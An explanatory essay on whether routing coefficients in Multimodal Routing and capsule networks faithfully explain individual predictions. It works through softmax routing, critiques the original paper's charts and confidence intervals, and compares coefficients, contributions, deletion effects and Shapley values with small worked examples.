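# Routing Coefficients as Explanations of Individual Predictions

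## What routing coefficients are and what they are said to explain

Routing coefficients are weights between 0 and 1 that some neural networks use to divide their internal features among the possible outputs. The networks compute new weights for each input. Suppose such a network labels video clips with emotions. In one clip a woman tells a story and smiles, the network outputs "happy", and a chart beside the label shows a high weight between "happy" and a feature that combines her words with her face. Most people will take the chart to mean that the network labeled the clip "happy" because of what she said together with how she looked. Is that the real reason?

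*Multimodal Routing* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces its emotion-recognition model with a very similar sketch, in which the text-and-face feature connects to "happy" in one clip and to "sad" in another. The weight therefore depends on the clip as well as on the trained network, which makes it attractive as an explanation of a single case.

Researchers still offer routing coefficients as explanations, now for predictions about patients. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (Hooman, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses routing to predict deaths and diagnoses in intensive care from measurements, clinical notes and chest X-rays. It presents the coefficients and related weights as insight into "the reasoning behind the model's decision" for each patient. A doctor who believes the X-ray drove a prediction will recheck the X-ray, and perhaps not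 the notes.

### From features to a label

A feature is a vector (a list of numbers) that the network computes from part of the input: the words, the voice, or the words and the face together. Each label has a concept, which is also a vector, and the network builds it by mixing the features. The routing coefficient r_ij is the weight of feature i in concept j. The network then turns each concept into a single raw score, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities.

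The softmax function produces the coefficients. It converts any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If a feature matches "happy", "sad" and "angry" with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the coefficients are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The coefficients depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three coefficients, so 0.67 shows that the feature fits "happy" better than it fits the other labels, but not how well it fits any of them. If the gaps shrink to a tenth, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the coefficients become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and "happy" still has the tallest bar in a bar chart even though the three are close.

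This is soft assignment, meaning that every concept gets some of the feature. Hard assignment would give the whole feature to one concept. Tsai and colleagues say that routing aims to assign each feature to a single concept, but that the assignment is soft in reality.

Routing coefficients are similar to attention weights, which are better known. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses attention weights to average its inputs when it computes an output, and for each output the weights add up to 1 over the inputs. Routing coefficients usually add up to 1 over the outputs for each input, as De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey of the field, *Learning with Capsules*.

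The direction in which coefficients are summed changes what each one means, so a reader has to know it before interpreting them. Suppose the text-and-face feature gives 0.8 of its weight to "happy", the voice gives 0.7 and the text alone gives 0.5. These numbers add up to 2, so they can't be shares of the total support for "happy". The 0.8 means only that four fifths of the text-and-face feature's weight goes to "happy". Some designers sum in the other direction. Hooman and colleagues make the coefficients for each patient and diagnosis add up to 1 over their ten "routes", their word for features, so in their model 0.8 would be a share of the weight flowing into the diagnosis.

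### Capsule networks and routing by agreement

The method comes from image recognition. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a network built from capsules. Each capsule is a small group of neurons that together output a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and orientation.

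Suppose a capsule that detects noses sits one layer below a capsule for faces and a capsule for houses. The network multiplies the nose capsule's vector by a learned matrix to get its vote, which predicts the face's position and orientation. Capsules for eyes and mouths also produce votes. If the votes for the face are close together, a face is probably there, because long vectors rarely coincide by chance.

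Routing by agreement turns this idea into a loop. Each pair of lower capsule i and upper capsule j has a routing score b_ij, which starts at 0, so that all the coefficients start equal. The network adds up the votes for each upper capsule, weighted by the coefficients, and rescales the sum to a length below 1. Call the result v_j. The network then measures how far each vote agrees with v_j by taking their scalar product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. It adds that agreement to the routing score and applies the softmax again:

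b_ij ← b_ij + v_j · (f_i W_ij)

r_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik)

Here f_i is the lower capsule's vector, W_ij the learned matrix and f_i W_ij the vote. If the nose's vote has an agreement of 0.8 with the face and −0.2 with the house, and we assume for simplicity that these values stay fixed, the nose's coefficient for the face is 0.50 in the first round, 0.73 in the second and 0.88 in the third. In a real network the agreement also changes, because giving a vote more weight moves v_j closer to that vote. Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds.

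The votes stay fixed during the loop, but the weight of each vote changes depending on where the others point. The nose's coefficient would have been lower if the votes from the eyes and mouth had pointed elsewhere. So although charts attach a coefficient to one feature, it partly measures how well that feature fits with the rest.

Repeated routing improved recognition of images showing two overlapping handwritten digits. Sabour and colleagues' network had an error rate of 7.5 per cent with one round of routing and 5.2 per cent with three. But accuracy cannot show whether the coefficients explain any particular answer.

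Their larger hope was that routing would produce a tree of parts and wholes, with each active capsule assigned to one parent in the layer above, such as a nose to a face and a face to a person. The network would carve this "parse tree" out of its fixed connections "like a sculpture is carved from a rock", and the coefficients would then show how the network had analysed the scene. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) still describes extracting a parse tree from the coupling coefficients, the capsule literature's name for routing coefficients. But *Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) points out that nothing in ordinary routing forces a part to give a weight of 1 to its parent and 0 to everything else, as it ideally would.

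In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) looked for a parse tree in 121 network designs and found none. They measured how much each capsule's coefficients varied from image to image. In a network with up to 16 capsules per layer, trained on handwritten digits, the capsules in two of the middle layers had on average fewer than two effective destinations each. Once a capsule was active, its route depended little on the image. Routing varied more only in the last routing layer, which feeds the class capsules directly, and Mitterreiter and colleagues attributed this to the training signal from the labels.

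The emotion model's routing runs directly from features to labels and so resembles that last layer, which means this does not discredit the model. But it does suggest checking whether the coefficients change from clip to clip. If the coefficient from the text-and-face feature to "happy" is 0.8 in every clip, regardless of what the woman says or how she looks, it cannot explain why this clip got the label and another did not.

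### One prediction or the average

Tsai and colleagues offer both local interpretations, which account for one prediction, and global interpretations, which average over a dataset. In their test of how positive or negative film reviewers sounded, on a seven-point scale, the average coefficient from the voice to "most negative" had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.75. An even split over the seven labels would give 0.14. This is good evidence of a general tendency in the model, but it is little guide to the prediction for any one reviewer. A feature whose coefficient to a label is 0.9 in half the clips and 0.1 in the other half averages 0.5, which is far from its coefficient in every clip.

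Hooman and colleagues add an intermediate level by averaging routing coefficients over families of diagnoses, such as all heart conditions. This can help a hospital see which kinds of data a model relies on for its cardiac patients, but, like any average, it may not describe an individual patient.

Averages and distributions of coefficients are also easy to over-interpret. *CapsFake* (2025), which presents a detector for images altered with AI editing tools, plots a histogram of the detector's coefficients over a whole test set. Coefficients for visual features lie between 0.0018 and 0.0030, and those for text between 0.001 and 0.005. The paper interprets the narrow visual range as a sign of "strong and consistent contributions". The range does suggest consistency, but it lies entirely within the text range, so it gives no reason to call the visual contribution stronger.

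### Faithful or merely convincing

The chart for the smiling woman is persuasive largely because viewers would have given the same reason themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, the network might have relied on the title of a film that cheerful reviewers in its training data happened to mention. The title would reach the text-and-face feature through the transcript, the coefficient would be just as high, and viewers would still attribute the prediction to the smile.

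The confusion can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

Showing that people work better with the explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful either. In another of their thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not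 need an explanation.

Tsai and colleagues list their model under "interpretable methods" in their results. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such a label "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and hold that a model with built-in explanations has to pass the same tests as one explained afterwards by a separate tool.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that needs verifying has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that the coefficients describe one step of the computation, in which the network used these weights to combine these features into the concept "happy" for this clip. The strong claim is that the coefficients are the reasons for this prediction. Hooman and colleagues make the strong claim when they write about the reasoning behind a decision.

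The debate over attention weights has a similar split. *There is More to Attention* (2025) cites the view that attention can be *an* explanation of a model's behaviour without being *the* explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends using attention where the goal is "architectural faithfulness", which is close to the weak claim.

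The weak claim is fairly easy to check by saving the coefficients from the final round, rebuilding the concepts from them, and seeing whether the same logits come out. It can fail because of simple mistakes, such as saving the coefficients from an earlier round or rescaling them to make a chart tidier. When the claim holds, it is useful because the coefficients did take part in the computation, but it is also limited. The network multiplies each feature by other numbers besides the coefficient, and a feature with a high coefficient can even lower the logit of the label it goes to.

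Testing the strong claim requires experiments that alter the network. If the text-and-face feature is the reason for "happy", deleting it should lower the score for "happy" more than deleting a feature with a small coefficient does, and keeping only the features with large coefficients should mostly preserve the prediction. The coefficients can also be altered. If someone replaces them with equal weights and the network still outputs "happy" with the same confidence, the particular values on the chart did not determine the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that critics of attention found such cases, in which different weights gave nearly identical predictions.

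Comparisons between cases also bear on the strong claim, though less directly. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many such tests assume that a model which treats two similar inputs alike must have reasoned alike, and that two models which always give the same answers must reason in the same way. Under the first assumption, two nearly identical clips with the same label should have similar coefficients. The second assumption seems more doubtful, because two networks could reach the same answers by different means, in which case their coefficients should differ.

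Deletion has a weakness too, because it works best when the features contribute independently, and here they overlap. The woman's words feed both the text feature and the text-and-face feature. If one is removed, the other may compensate, so a small drop in the score does not prove that the deleted feature contributed nothing to the original prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a yes-or-no test of faithfulness in some case, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs. A clip in which routing coefficients mislead therefore doesn't show that they are useless everywhere. Similarly, if deleting the top feature changes the prediction from "happy" to "neutral" in one clip, this supports the strong reading only for that clip.

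## How Multimodal Routing computes its coefficients and why its authors read them as explanations

Tsai and colleagues built Multimodal Routing to find out how much of a prediction comes from the words, the voice or the face alone, and how much comes from combinations of them. In their view, LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining a trained model without using its internal workings, could measure the contribution of single kinds of input but not of combinations. A linear model can include combinations, but it gives each feature the same weight in every clip, so they argued that it cannot explain an individual prediction.

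That slightly understates what linear models can explain. If such a model multiplies a smile score by 2, the smile adds 6 to the total in a clip where the score is 3 and nothing in a clip where it is 0. Those contributions already explain each prediction. Weights that change with the input may make a better model, but explaining one prediction doesn't require them.

### Seven features from three streams

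The model receives three streams of preprocessed data for each clip: word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) for the transcript, facial measurements from a commercial program called Facet, and voice measurements from an audio toolkit called COVAREP. Tsai and colleagues aligned the face and voice measurements with the words, so each time step covers one word.

The network computes seven features from these streams. Each feature is a vector of 64 numbers. Three features each use a single stream (text, voice or face), three use a pair of streams, and one uses all three. Each feature's encoder receives only that feature's streams, so the voice feature cannot depend on the transcript.

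But the text-and-face encoder receives the whole transcript, and it may pass on only information that the text already contains. Tsai and colleagues call its output an interaction feature, although nothing in their method forces it to contain only what words and face convey together. A high coefficient from the text-and-face feature to "happy" may therefore mean that the model used the words and made little use of the smile.

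The encoder is MulT, an earlier model introduced in *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (2019). MulT uses attention between streams, so each word, for example, draws on a weighted average of the facial measurements. In one clip, the weights for the words "movie" and "disappointing" were high at moments when the speaker's expression changed sharply. The encoder therefore does a good deal of mixing and selecting before routing starts, and the routing coefficients cover only the last stage.

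For each feature, the encoder also produces one number, which a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1. This value, the activation p_i, measures how strongly the feature is present in the clip, regardless of the label.

### The routing loop

The routing procedure takes the features f_i, the activations p_i and a learned matrix W_ij for every pair of feature and concept. With seven features and seven sentiment labels there are 49 matrices, each with 64 × 64 numbers. The procedure then runs as follows:

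1. Set every concept c_j to a random vector.
2. Score each feature against each concept: s_ij = (f_i W_ij) · c_j
3. Turn the scores into coefficients: r_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)
4. Rebuild each concept from the votes: c_j = Σ_i p_i r_ij (f_i W_ij)
5. Go back to step 2, or stop and return the concepts.

Tsai and colleagues go through steps 2 to 4 twice.

A small example shows what the second pass does. Suppose there are two labels, "happy" and "sad", and three features, each with an activation of 1, and that each vote has two numbers instead of 64. The votes for "happy" are (2, 0) from the text-and-face feature, (1, 0) from the voice feature and (1, 0) from the text feature. The votes for "sad", in the same order, are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). If the random starting vectors are very short, all the scores in the first round are close to 0 and every coefficient is close to 0.5. The new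 concept for each label is then half the sum of its votes. For "happy", this is (2, 0). For "sad", the first two votes cancel out, which leaves (0, 0.5).

In the second round, the text-and-face feature scores 4 for "happy" and 0 for "sad", so its coefficient for "happy" rises to 0.98. The coefficient for voice reaches 0.88 and the one for text 0.82. These coefficients give a final concept of (3.66, 0) for "happy", and the loop ends. A chart would show these coefficients, which measure agreement with the first-round concept, (2, 0), because the network never compares the votes with the final concept.

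Multimodal Routing computes the scores afresh in each round and leaves the concepts at full length, whereas the capsule routing of Sabour and colleagues adds each round's agreement to the previous scores and shrinks every vector to a length below 1. Nothing in Multimodal Routing therefore keeps the scores small. With two labels, a gap of 5 between their scores is enough for a coefficient of 0.99, so coefficients in a trained model could easily be close to 0 or 1.

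In the first round, the network compares each vote with a random vector unrelated to the clip, so the first coefficients are arbitrary unless training has adapted the matrices to fixed starting vectors. The paper does not say whether the network draws these vectors once or again for every clip. If it draws them again each time, the same clip could produce somewhat different coefficients on different runs. A user can check this by running one clip twenty times and comparing the coefficients.

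An easy alternative is to start every upper unit at 0, which makes all the first-round coefficients equal. Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) do this in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*, which has the same first author as Multimodal Routing and describes a very similar loop for image recognition. Random starting values led to similar accuracy, but training took longer to get there. They call the attention "inverted" because its softmax runs in the opposite direction from that of ordinary attention.

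Once the concepts are ready, the model takes the product of each one with a learned readout vector o_j to get the logit:

logit_j = o_j · c_j = Σ_i p_i r_ij (o_j · f_i W_ij)

For sentiment, a softmax turns the seven logits into probabilities. Emotions can occur together, so for emotion tasks the model applies a sigmoid to each logit and makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each emotion. In both tasks, the routing coefficients must add up to 1 over the labels. If a speaker is both sad and angry and the voice fits both labels equally well, its coefficient for each label can be at most 0.5, even if the model predicts both emotions with probability near 1. A middling coefficient in an emotion task therefore doesn't indicate weak evidence.

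### From weights to reasons

Tsai and colleagues give three reasons for treating the coefficients as explanations. First, the softmax divides each feature among the concepts, so a coefficient is high only when the feature agrees with one concept and not with the others. Second, the logit is a sum with one term per feature. Third, the activations and coefficients differ from clip to clip, while the matrices and readout vectors stay the same after training. They conclude that the activations p_i and coefficients r_ij can be read, for a single clip, as "the effects of the feature" on the logit.

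The premise about agreement is slightly too strong, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A feature with scores of −10, −14 and −14 disagrees with all three concepts, but its coefficient for the first is still 0.96.

The most useful property of the design is that the logit is a sum, so anyone with the saved coefficients can rebuild it exactly. The weak claim, that the coefficients describe a step in the computation, is therefore true by construction. But the terms of the sum are not independent, because each coefficient depends on concepts that all seven features helped to build. If the woman in the clip had told the same story in a flat voice, the coefficient of the text feature could have changed too, even though her words were the same. So we can't work out from the sum what the logit would have been with a different voice.

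The step from the premises to the conclusion is even weaker. Tsai and colleagues note that a feature adds a large amount to a logit when the activation, the coefficient, and the product of the readout vector and the vote are all large. They then interpret only the first two, although the product contains f_i, so it also changes with every clip, and it can be negative.

### Accuracy with and without routing

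The experiments use two collections of video clips. CMU-MOSEI has 23,454 clips of film reviews from YouTube. Human annotators rated each clip's sentiment from −3 (most negative) to 3 (most positive) and marked six emotions. IEMOCAP has about 10,000 clips, and Tsai and colleagues used four of its emotion labels.

They compared the full model with a version that runs only one round of routing and with a linear baseline, which they call a generalized additive model. The baseline sums the seven features and applies a single linear transformation, without routing coefficients. They also included MulT on its own, which they class as uninterpretable. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

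| Model | CMU-MOSEI sentiment (seven classes) | IEMOCAP happy | IEMOCAP sad | IEMOCAP angry | IEMOCAP neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | 48.6 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 67.4 |
| Routing, one round | 50.6 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
| Routing, two rounds | 51.6 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| MulT | 51.8 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 72.4 |

On sentiment, the routing model scores only 0.2 points below MulT. The gap is larger for some emotions, at 3.4 points for "happy", but the routing model does slightly better on "angry". Tsai and colleagues count the model as better than the best earlier result, or within one point of it, on 74 per cent of their reported metrics. These are respectable results for a model with such a simple last stage.

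The contribution of the coefficients themselves is harder to determine. The routing model beats the linear baseline by three points on sentiment, but it also has activations and a separate matrix for each pair of feature and concept. A fairer control would keep those and fix every coefficient at one seventh. The version with one routing round is a poor substitute because its coefficients come from a comparison with random vectors, and it does worse than the linear baseline on three of the four IEMOCAP emotions. The second round does seem to help, since it improves all five figures in the table. But the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so a one-point difference could be partly due to chance.

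### Six clips

For local interpretation, Tsai and colleagues chart the product p_i r_ij for six clips, three from the sentiment task and three from the emotion task, and discuss two of the clips in detail.

In one example, a man introduces the film *Sweeney Todd*, says it is a musical and advises people who dislike musicals not to see it. The annotators labeled the clip neutral. The transcript contains the word "don't" and the man frowns, and either could suggest a negative opinion. The chart shows a high value for the text-and-face feature. Tsai and colleagues find this sensible because only the words and the face together show that the man is not judging the film.

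In the other, a woman describes a successful audition for a Broadway show. She says the word "love", smiles dramatically and speaks in a happy tone. The feature that combines all three streams has a high value for "happy", which again matches what a viewer would expect.

These tests check whether the charts look plausible. They would be more convincing if some other chart would have looked wrong, but almost any chart for the *Sweeney Todd* clip is easy to justify. One could explain the highest value for the text feature by saying that the man merely describes the film, or a high value for the voice by saying that he sounds calm. The paper also does not say how Tsai and colleagues chose these six clips from more than 23,000, so they may not be representative.

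A more practical problem is that the charts show the values for each clip's true label, which may not be the label the model predicted. The model is wrong nearly half the time on the seven sentiment classes. When it classifies a neutral clip as negative, a chart for "neutral" explains a prediction the model did not make. Someone auditing a prediction should plot the values for the predicted label, and perhaps those for the runner-up as well.

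### Averages over the dataset

The global interpretation uses more data. Tsai and colleagues compare each average coefficient with an even split, which is 1/7, or 0.143, for sentiment. The averages far above this include the voice's for "most negative", with an interval of 0.531 to 0.747, and the text-and-voice feature's for "most positive", with an interval of 0.728 to 0.904. For the emotions, the largest values connect the text-and-voice feature with surprise, the text with fear, the voice-and-face feature with anger, and the voice with disgust.

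The average routing coefficients that Tsai and colleagues report cover the whole dataset, including positive clips, so they do not support the conclusion that the model relies on the voice for its most negative predictions. On average, the voice sends about two thirds of its weight to "most negative", and the text-and-voice feature sends about four fifths of its weight to "most positive". A typical clip must show both patterns at once, yet it cannot be very negative and very positive. The averages therefore look like fixed assignments of features to labels, much like those Mitterreiter and colleagues found in the middle layers of capsule networks. Whether the voice raises or lowers the score for "most negative" in a given clip depends on its vote.

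In *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences*, a model that received only the voice got 41.4 per cent of the seven-class labels right, against 43.5 per cent for the face alone and 46.5 per cent for the text alone. These figures come from data without word alignment, and the voice could still be decisive for a few angry reviewers even if it is the weakest stream overall. Even so, they are a reason to test the claim about the voice before repeating it.

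The emotion results show that a coefficient can be high for a label that the model never outputs. Tsai and colleagues remark that so few clips show surprise that the model always predicts its absence. Yet they also report that the model relies on the text-and-voice feature "for predicting emotion surprise", with an interval of 0.462 to 0.615.

Fear appears to be a second case. All five models in the comparison have an accuracy of 90.5 per cent on it, and the routing model has an F1 score of 86.0, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. If F1 is weighted by how common each answer is, as is usual on these datasets, a model that always answered "no fear" would also score 86.0. The reported link between text and fear would then not describe any prediction of fear.

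The comparison with an even split is also a problem. Tsai and colleagues infer that the face alone doesn't contribute significantly to any sentiment, because its coefficients are close to 1/7. But every feature has the same total weight to distribute, and a feature that distributes it evenly still has a different vote for each label, so it can affect the logits differently. Some of the face's coefficients are also significantly high by the paper's own criterion. For example, the interval for mildly negative sentiment is 0.205 to 0.220, entirely above 1/7 (about 0.143). The activations support the paper's conclusion better. When Tsai and colleagues multiply the face's coefficients by its activations, the averages fall by about half, which suggests that the network weakens the face feature.

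An even split across the six emotions would be 1/6, or 0.167, but the caption uses 1/7, or 0.143, for both tasks. The highest interval for "sad", from the feature that combines all three streams, is 0.146 to 0.197, which lies above 1/7 but includes 1/6. With the correct threshold of 1/6, no feature has a significantly high coefficient for "sad".

### What Tsai and colleagues sampled

The intervals are also surprisingly wide. By the paper's formula, a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 × s/√n on either side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation of the coefficient and n is the number of clips. The interval for the coefficient from the voice to "most negative" is 0.639 ± 0.108. Numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.639 have a standard deviation of at most √(0.639 × 0.361) = 0.48, and reach it only if they are all 0 or 1. Setting 1.96 × 0.48/√n equal to 0.108 gives n = 76, the largest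 number of clips consistent with this interval.

Under the paper's formula, the interval comes from at most about 76 clips. With a less extreme standard deviation of 0.3, it would come from about 30. The interval from the text-and-voice feature to "most positive" gives nearly the same maximum number of clips. If Tsai and colleagues had used all 23,454 clips, the interval for the voice could not have been wider than 0.633 to 0.645.

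The caption describes the values only as "sampled from" the task, and the paper does not give the sample size. The sample may have been small, or the intervals may reflect something other than variation between clips, such as differences between training runs.

Two more checks suggest that the numbers do not all come from the same clips and the same run. In every clip the coefficients of one feature add up to 1, so their averages should as well. The midpoints for the text add up to 1.04 and those for the voice-and-face feature to 0.94. And since an activation never exceeds 1, multiplying by it can only lower a coefficient. Yet the average for the voice and "most negative" rises from 0.64 to 0.69 when Tsai and colleagues include the activation. (Both checks assume that the intervals are symmetric around the mean, as the formula makes them.)

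An average of 0.64 is still far enough from 0.14 that even 30 randomly chosen clips would be enough to show the difference. The smaller differences in the table are much less reliable. Anyone reusing the intervals or applying the method to another model should first check the code to see what was sampled, then report the number of clips and how they were chosen.

### The appeal to psychology

Tsai and colleagues also compare their averages with research on people. In their model, the voice is important for negative sentiment and disgust, which they say agrees with a 2013 study of emotional sounds by Lima and others. The model connects anger with the voice and face together. For the finding that anger is more intense in that combination than in either alone, they cite Livingstone and Russo's *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (2018). They write that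 the agreement "confirms the validity of our interpretation".

The match is looser than this suggests. According to *EmoVoicePort*, PORTULAN CLARIN's online record of the sounds from the 2013 study, the sounds express four positive and four negative emotions, and 40 listeners identified the intended emotions with high accuracy. This shows that people can hear emotions in a voice, but it doesn't single out the negative ones.

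Livingstone and Russo recorded 24 actors speaking and singing neutral sentences with different emotions, and 247 people rated the recordings. Across all the emotions, the average intensity rating on a five-point scale was 3.68 for sound and picture together, 3.65 for picture alone and 3.38 for sound alone. When the actors spoke with strong anger, raters recognized it almost as often from sound alone (91 per cent) as from sound and picture together (94 per cent).

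The model's coefficients match human raters' results less well for disgust. The largest coefficient for disgust is for the voice alone, with an interval of 0.285 to 0.431. But Livingstone and Russo's raters recognized strongly expressed disgust in speech only 54 per cent of the time from the voice, compared with 68 per cent from the face and 88 per cent from both.

Neither a mismatch like this nor a match can prove whether the coefficients are right, since a network may use the voice where people use the face. The model learned from human annotators' labels, and it can reproduce their judgements in ways they would never have thought of. The comparison also uses averages, so even perfect agreement could not validate the chart for any one clip.

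An experiment that altered the coefficients in the model itself would have been more informative, but Tsai and colleagues do not report one. It would be unusually easy to run on Multimodal Routing, because the coefficients are explicit numbers in step 4 of the loop and a few lines of code could change them.

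## Working out what each feature contributed to one prediction

Tsai and colleagues' charts omit the product of the readout vector and the vote, which is one factor of each feature's contribution. Including it takes one more line of code and can reverse the ranking of the features.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a text feature and an audio feature (the speaker's voice), and two labels, "positive" and "negative". Both activations are 1, and the votes are as follows.

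| Feature | Vote for "positive" | Vote for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Text | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Audio | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The network starts with every coefficient at 0.5. The first concept for "positive" is therefore half the sum of its two votes, or (1.5, 0.5), and the first concept for "negative" is (0.5, 0.5). In the single routing iteration that follows, the text feature scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The audio feature scores 2 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The softmax turns these scores into "positive" coefficients of 0.92 for text and 0.82 for audio.

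Now suppose that training has produced the readout vector (0.1, 2) for "positive". Its product with the text vote is 0.1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 0.2, and its product with the audio vote is 0.1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2.1. Multiplying activation, coefficient and product gives the contributions:

text: 1 × 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.18

audio: 1 × 0.82 × 2.1 = 1.72

They add up to the logit, 1.90. The audio feature supplied nine tenths of it, although its coefficient is the smaller of the two.

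The third candidate is the deletion effect. Setting the text feature's activation to 0 removes its votes from every concept. When the routing is run again from the start, the coefficient from audio to "positive" falls from 0.82 to 0.62, and the logit falls from 1.90 to 1.31, a drop of 0.59. Removing the audio feature instead lowers the logit to 0.16, a drop of 1.74.

Depending on which number one uses, the text feature mattered slightly more than the audio, about a tenth as much, or about a third as much.

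A small change to the readout vector, from 0.1 to −0.1 in its first number, makes the disagreement worse. The text feature's contribution becomes −0.18, so the feature now counts against "positive", but its coefficient for "positive" is still 0.92. Removing the feature still lowers the logit, by 0.19.

| Readout vector for "positive" | Feature | Coefficient | Contribution | Deletion effect (drop in logit) |
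|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 2) | Text | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| (0.1, 2) | Audio | 0.82 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| (−0.1, 2) | Text | 0.92 | −0.18 | 0.19 |
| (−0.1, 2) | Audio | 0.82 | 1.55 | 1.53 |

### Why the three numbers disagree

The network computes the coefficients from the votes, the activations and the concepts, and applies the readout vector only after the last round. In any trained model of this kind, reversing the sign of every number in one readout vector would therefore reverse the sign of every contribution to that label but leave all the coefficients unchanged.

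A coefficient measures how well a vote agrees with the concept built from all the features, relative to the other concepts. A contribution also depends on how well the vote agrees with the readout vector. In the example, the first concept for "positive" points mostly along the first number, and the readout vector points mostly along the second. The text vote's second number is zero, so the vote agrees well with the concept but hardly affects the score.

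Coefficients track the score more closely in Sabour and colleagues' capsule networks, which take the probability of a class directly from the length of its capsule's vector, without a readout vector. Before the network rescales it, that length is a sum with one term per vote, and each term is the vote's coefficient times the part of the vote that points in the capsule's direction. A vote that agrees with the others therefore tends to get both a higher coefficient and a larger term. Multimodal Routing keeps the coefficients but replaces the length with a learned readout vector that can point in a different direction, which makes the coefficients a poorer guide to the score than they are in capsule networks.

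Coefficients also cannot be negative, because the softmax only produces positive numbers, so a chart of them doesn't show whether a feature counted for or against "positive". A feature that counts strongly against "positive" can have a small coefficient, or a large one and a negative product with the readout vector. Multiplying the coefficient by the length of the vote, as vector-norm analyses of attention do, doesn't recover the sign, since lengths are never negative either.

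The contribution and the deletion effect also differ because removing one feature changes the routing of the rest. When the text is removed, the logit drops by 0.59, of which 0.18 is the text feature's own contribution. The other 0.41 comes from the audio feature, whose coefficient falls by 0.20 once the text vote no longer pulls the concept for "positive" in its direction. A feature's contribution equals its deletion effect when the routing coefficients are held fixed, so removing the text while keeping the old coefficients lowers the logit by exactly 0.18.

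This also explains the odd third row of the table. The text feature subtracts 0.18 from the logit directly but adds 0.37 to it by raising the coefficient of the audio feature. A user who sees only the contribution will conclude that the text worked against the label, while a user who sees only the deletion effect will conclude that it supported the label. Both numbers are correct, but the contribution is part of how the network assembled this logit, while the deletion effect depends on what the network would have computed without the feature.

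### Sharing out the interaction

Contributions also sum to the model's output by construction, whereas deletion effects may not. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of explanation methods by Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), calls an explanation complete when its scores sum to this output. The deletion effects in the first half of the table sum to 2.33, more than the whole logit, because each includes the positive interaction between the two features.

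Shapley values, which Samek and colleagues describe as a broader form of deletion, divide the features' joint effect between them. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. The text feature adds 0.16 to the logit when it comes first and 0.59 when it comes after the audio feature, so its Shapley value is 0.38. The audio feature adds 1.31 when it comes first and 1.74 when it comes after the text feature, so its value is 1.52. The two values add up to the features' combined contribution of 1.90.

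Shapley values usually take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with every feature, and practical tools such as SHAP only estimate them from a sample. Exact values are practical for Multimodal Routing, which has seven features and therefore 128 combinations. The encoders need to run only once, because features are deleted after encoding, and the routing layer is small.

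However, all deletion methods run the model on incomplete inputs, and a model that always received seven features in training may behave strangely when it gets three. Contributions avoid this problem because they describe the run that produced the prediction.

### How often weights mislead in trained models

An example with invented numbers shows only that the disagreement is possible. Training adjusts the readout vectors and the votes together, so it could remove the disagreement. Tsai and colleagues do not report how often the feature with the largest coefficient also makes the largest contribution, although this would be easy to count with their code. The best evidence comes from attention models with the same algebra, in which a weight multiplies a vector and a learned readout turns the sum into a score.

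Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed a simple model that classifies texts as positive or negative. The model multiplies each word's attention weight by its polarity score, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the results to score the text. It uses separate learned vectors to compute the weight and the polarity. Sun and Lu followed the updates made during training and found that words strongly linked to either label tend to end up with high attention scores, while neutral words do not.

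This is a point in favour of the weights, because training can make them track importance even though the formula doesn't guarantee this. But it holds only if the two learned vectors are nearly at right angles or a scaling factor in the attention formula has a suitable value. If the scaling factor is too large, positive and negative words can get attention scores of opposite sign, and the words on one side then receive little weight. Even when these conditions are met, a high weight shows that a word matters but not which label it favours. Sun and Lu's analysis also assumes a balanced dataset and feeds plain word vectors to the attention layer.

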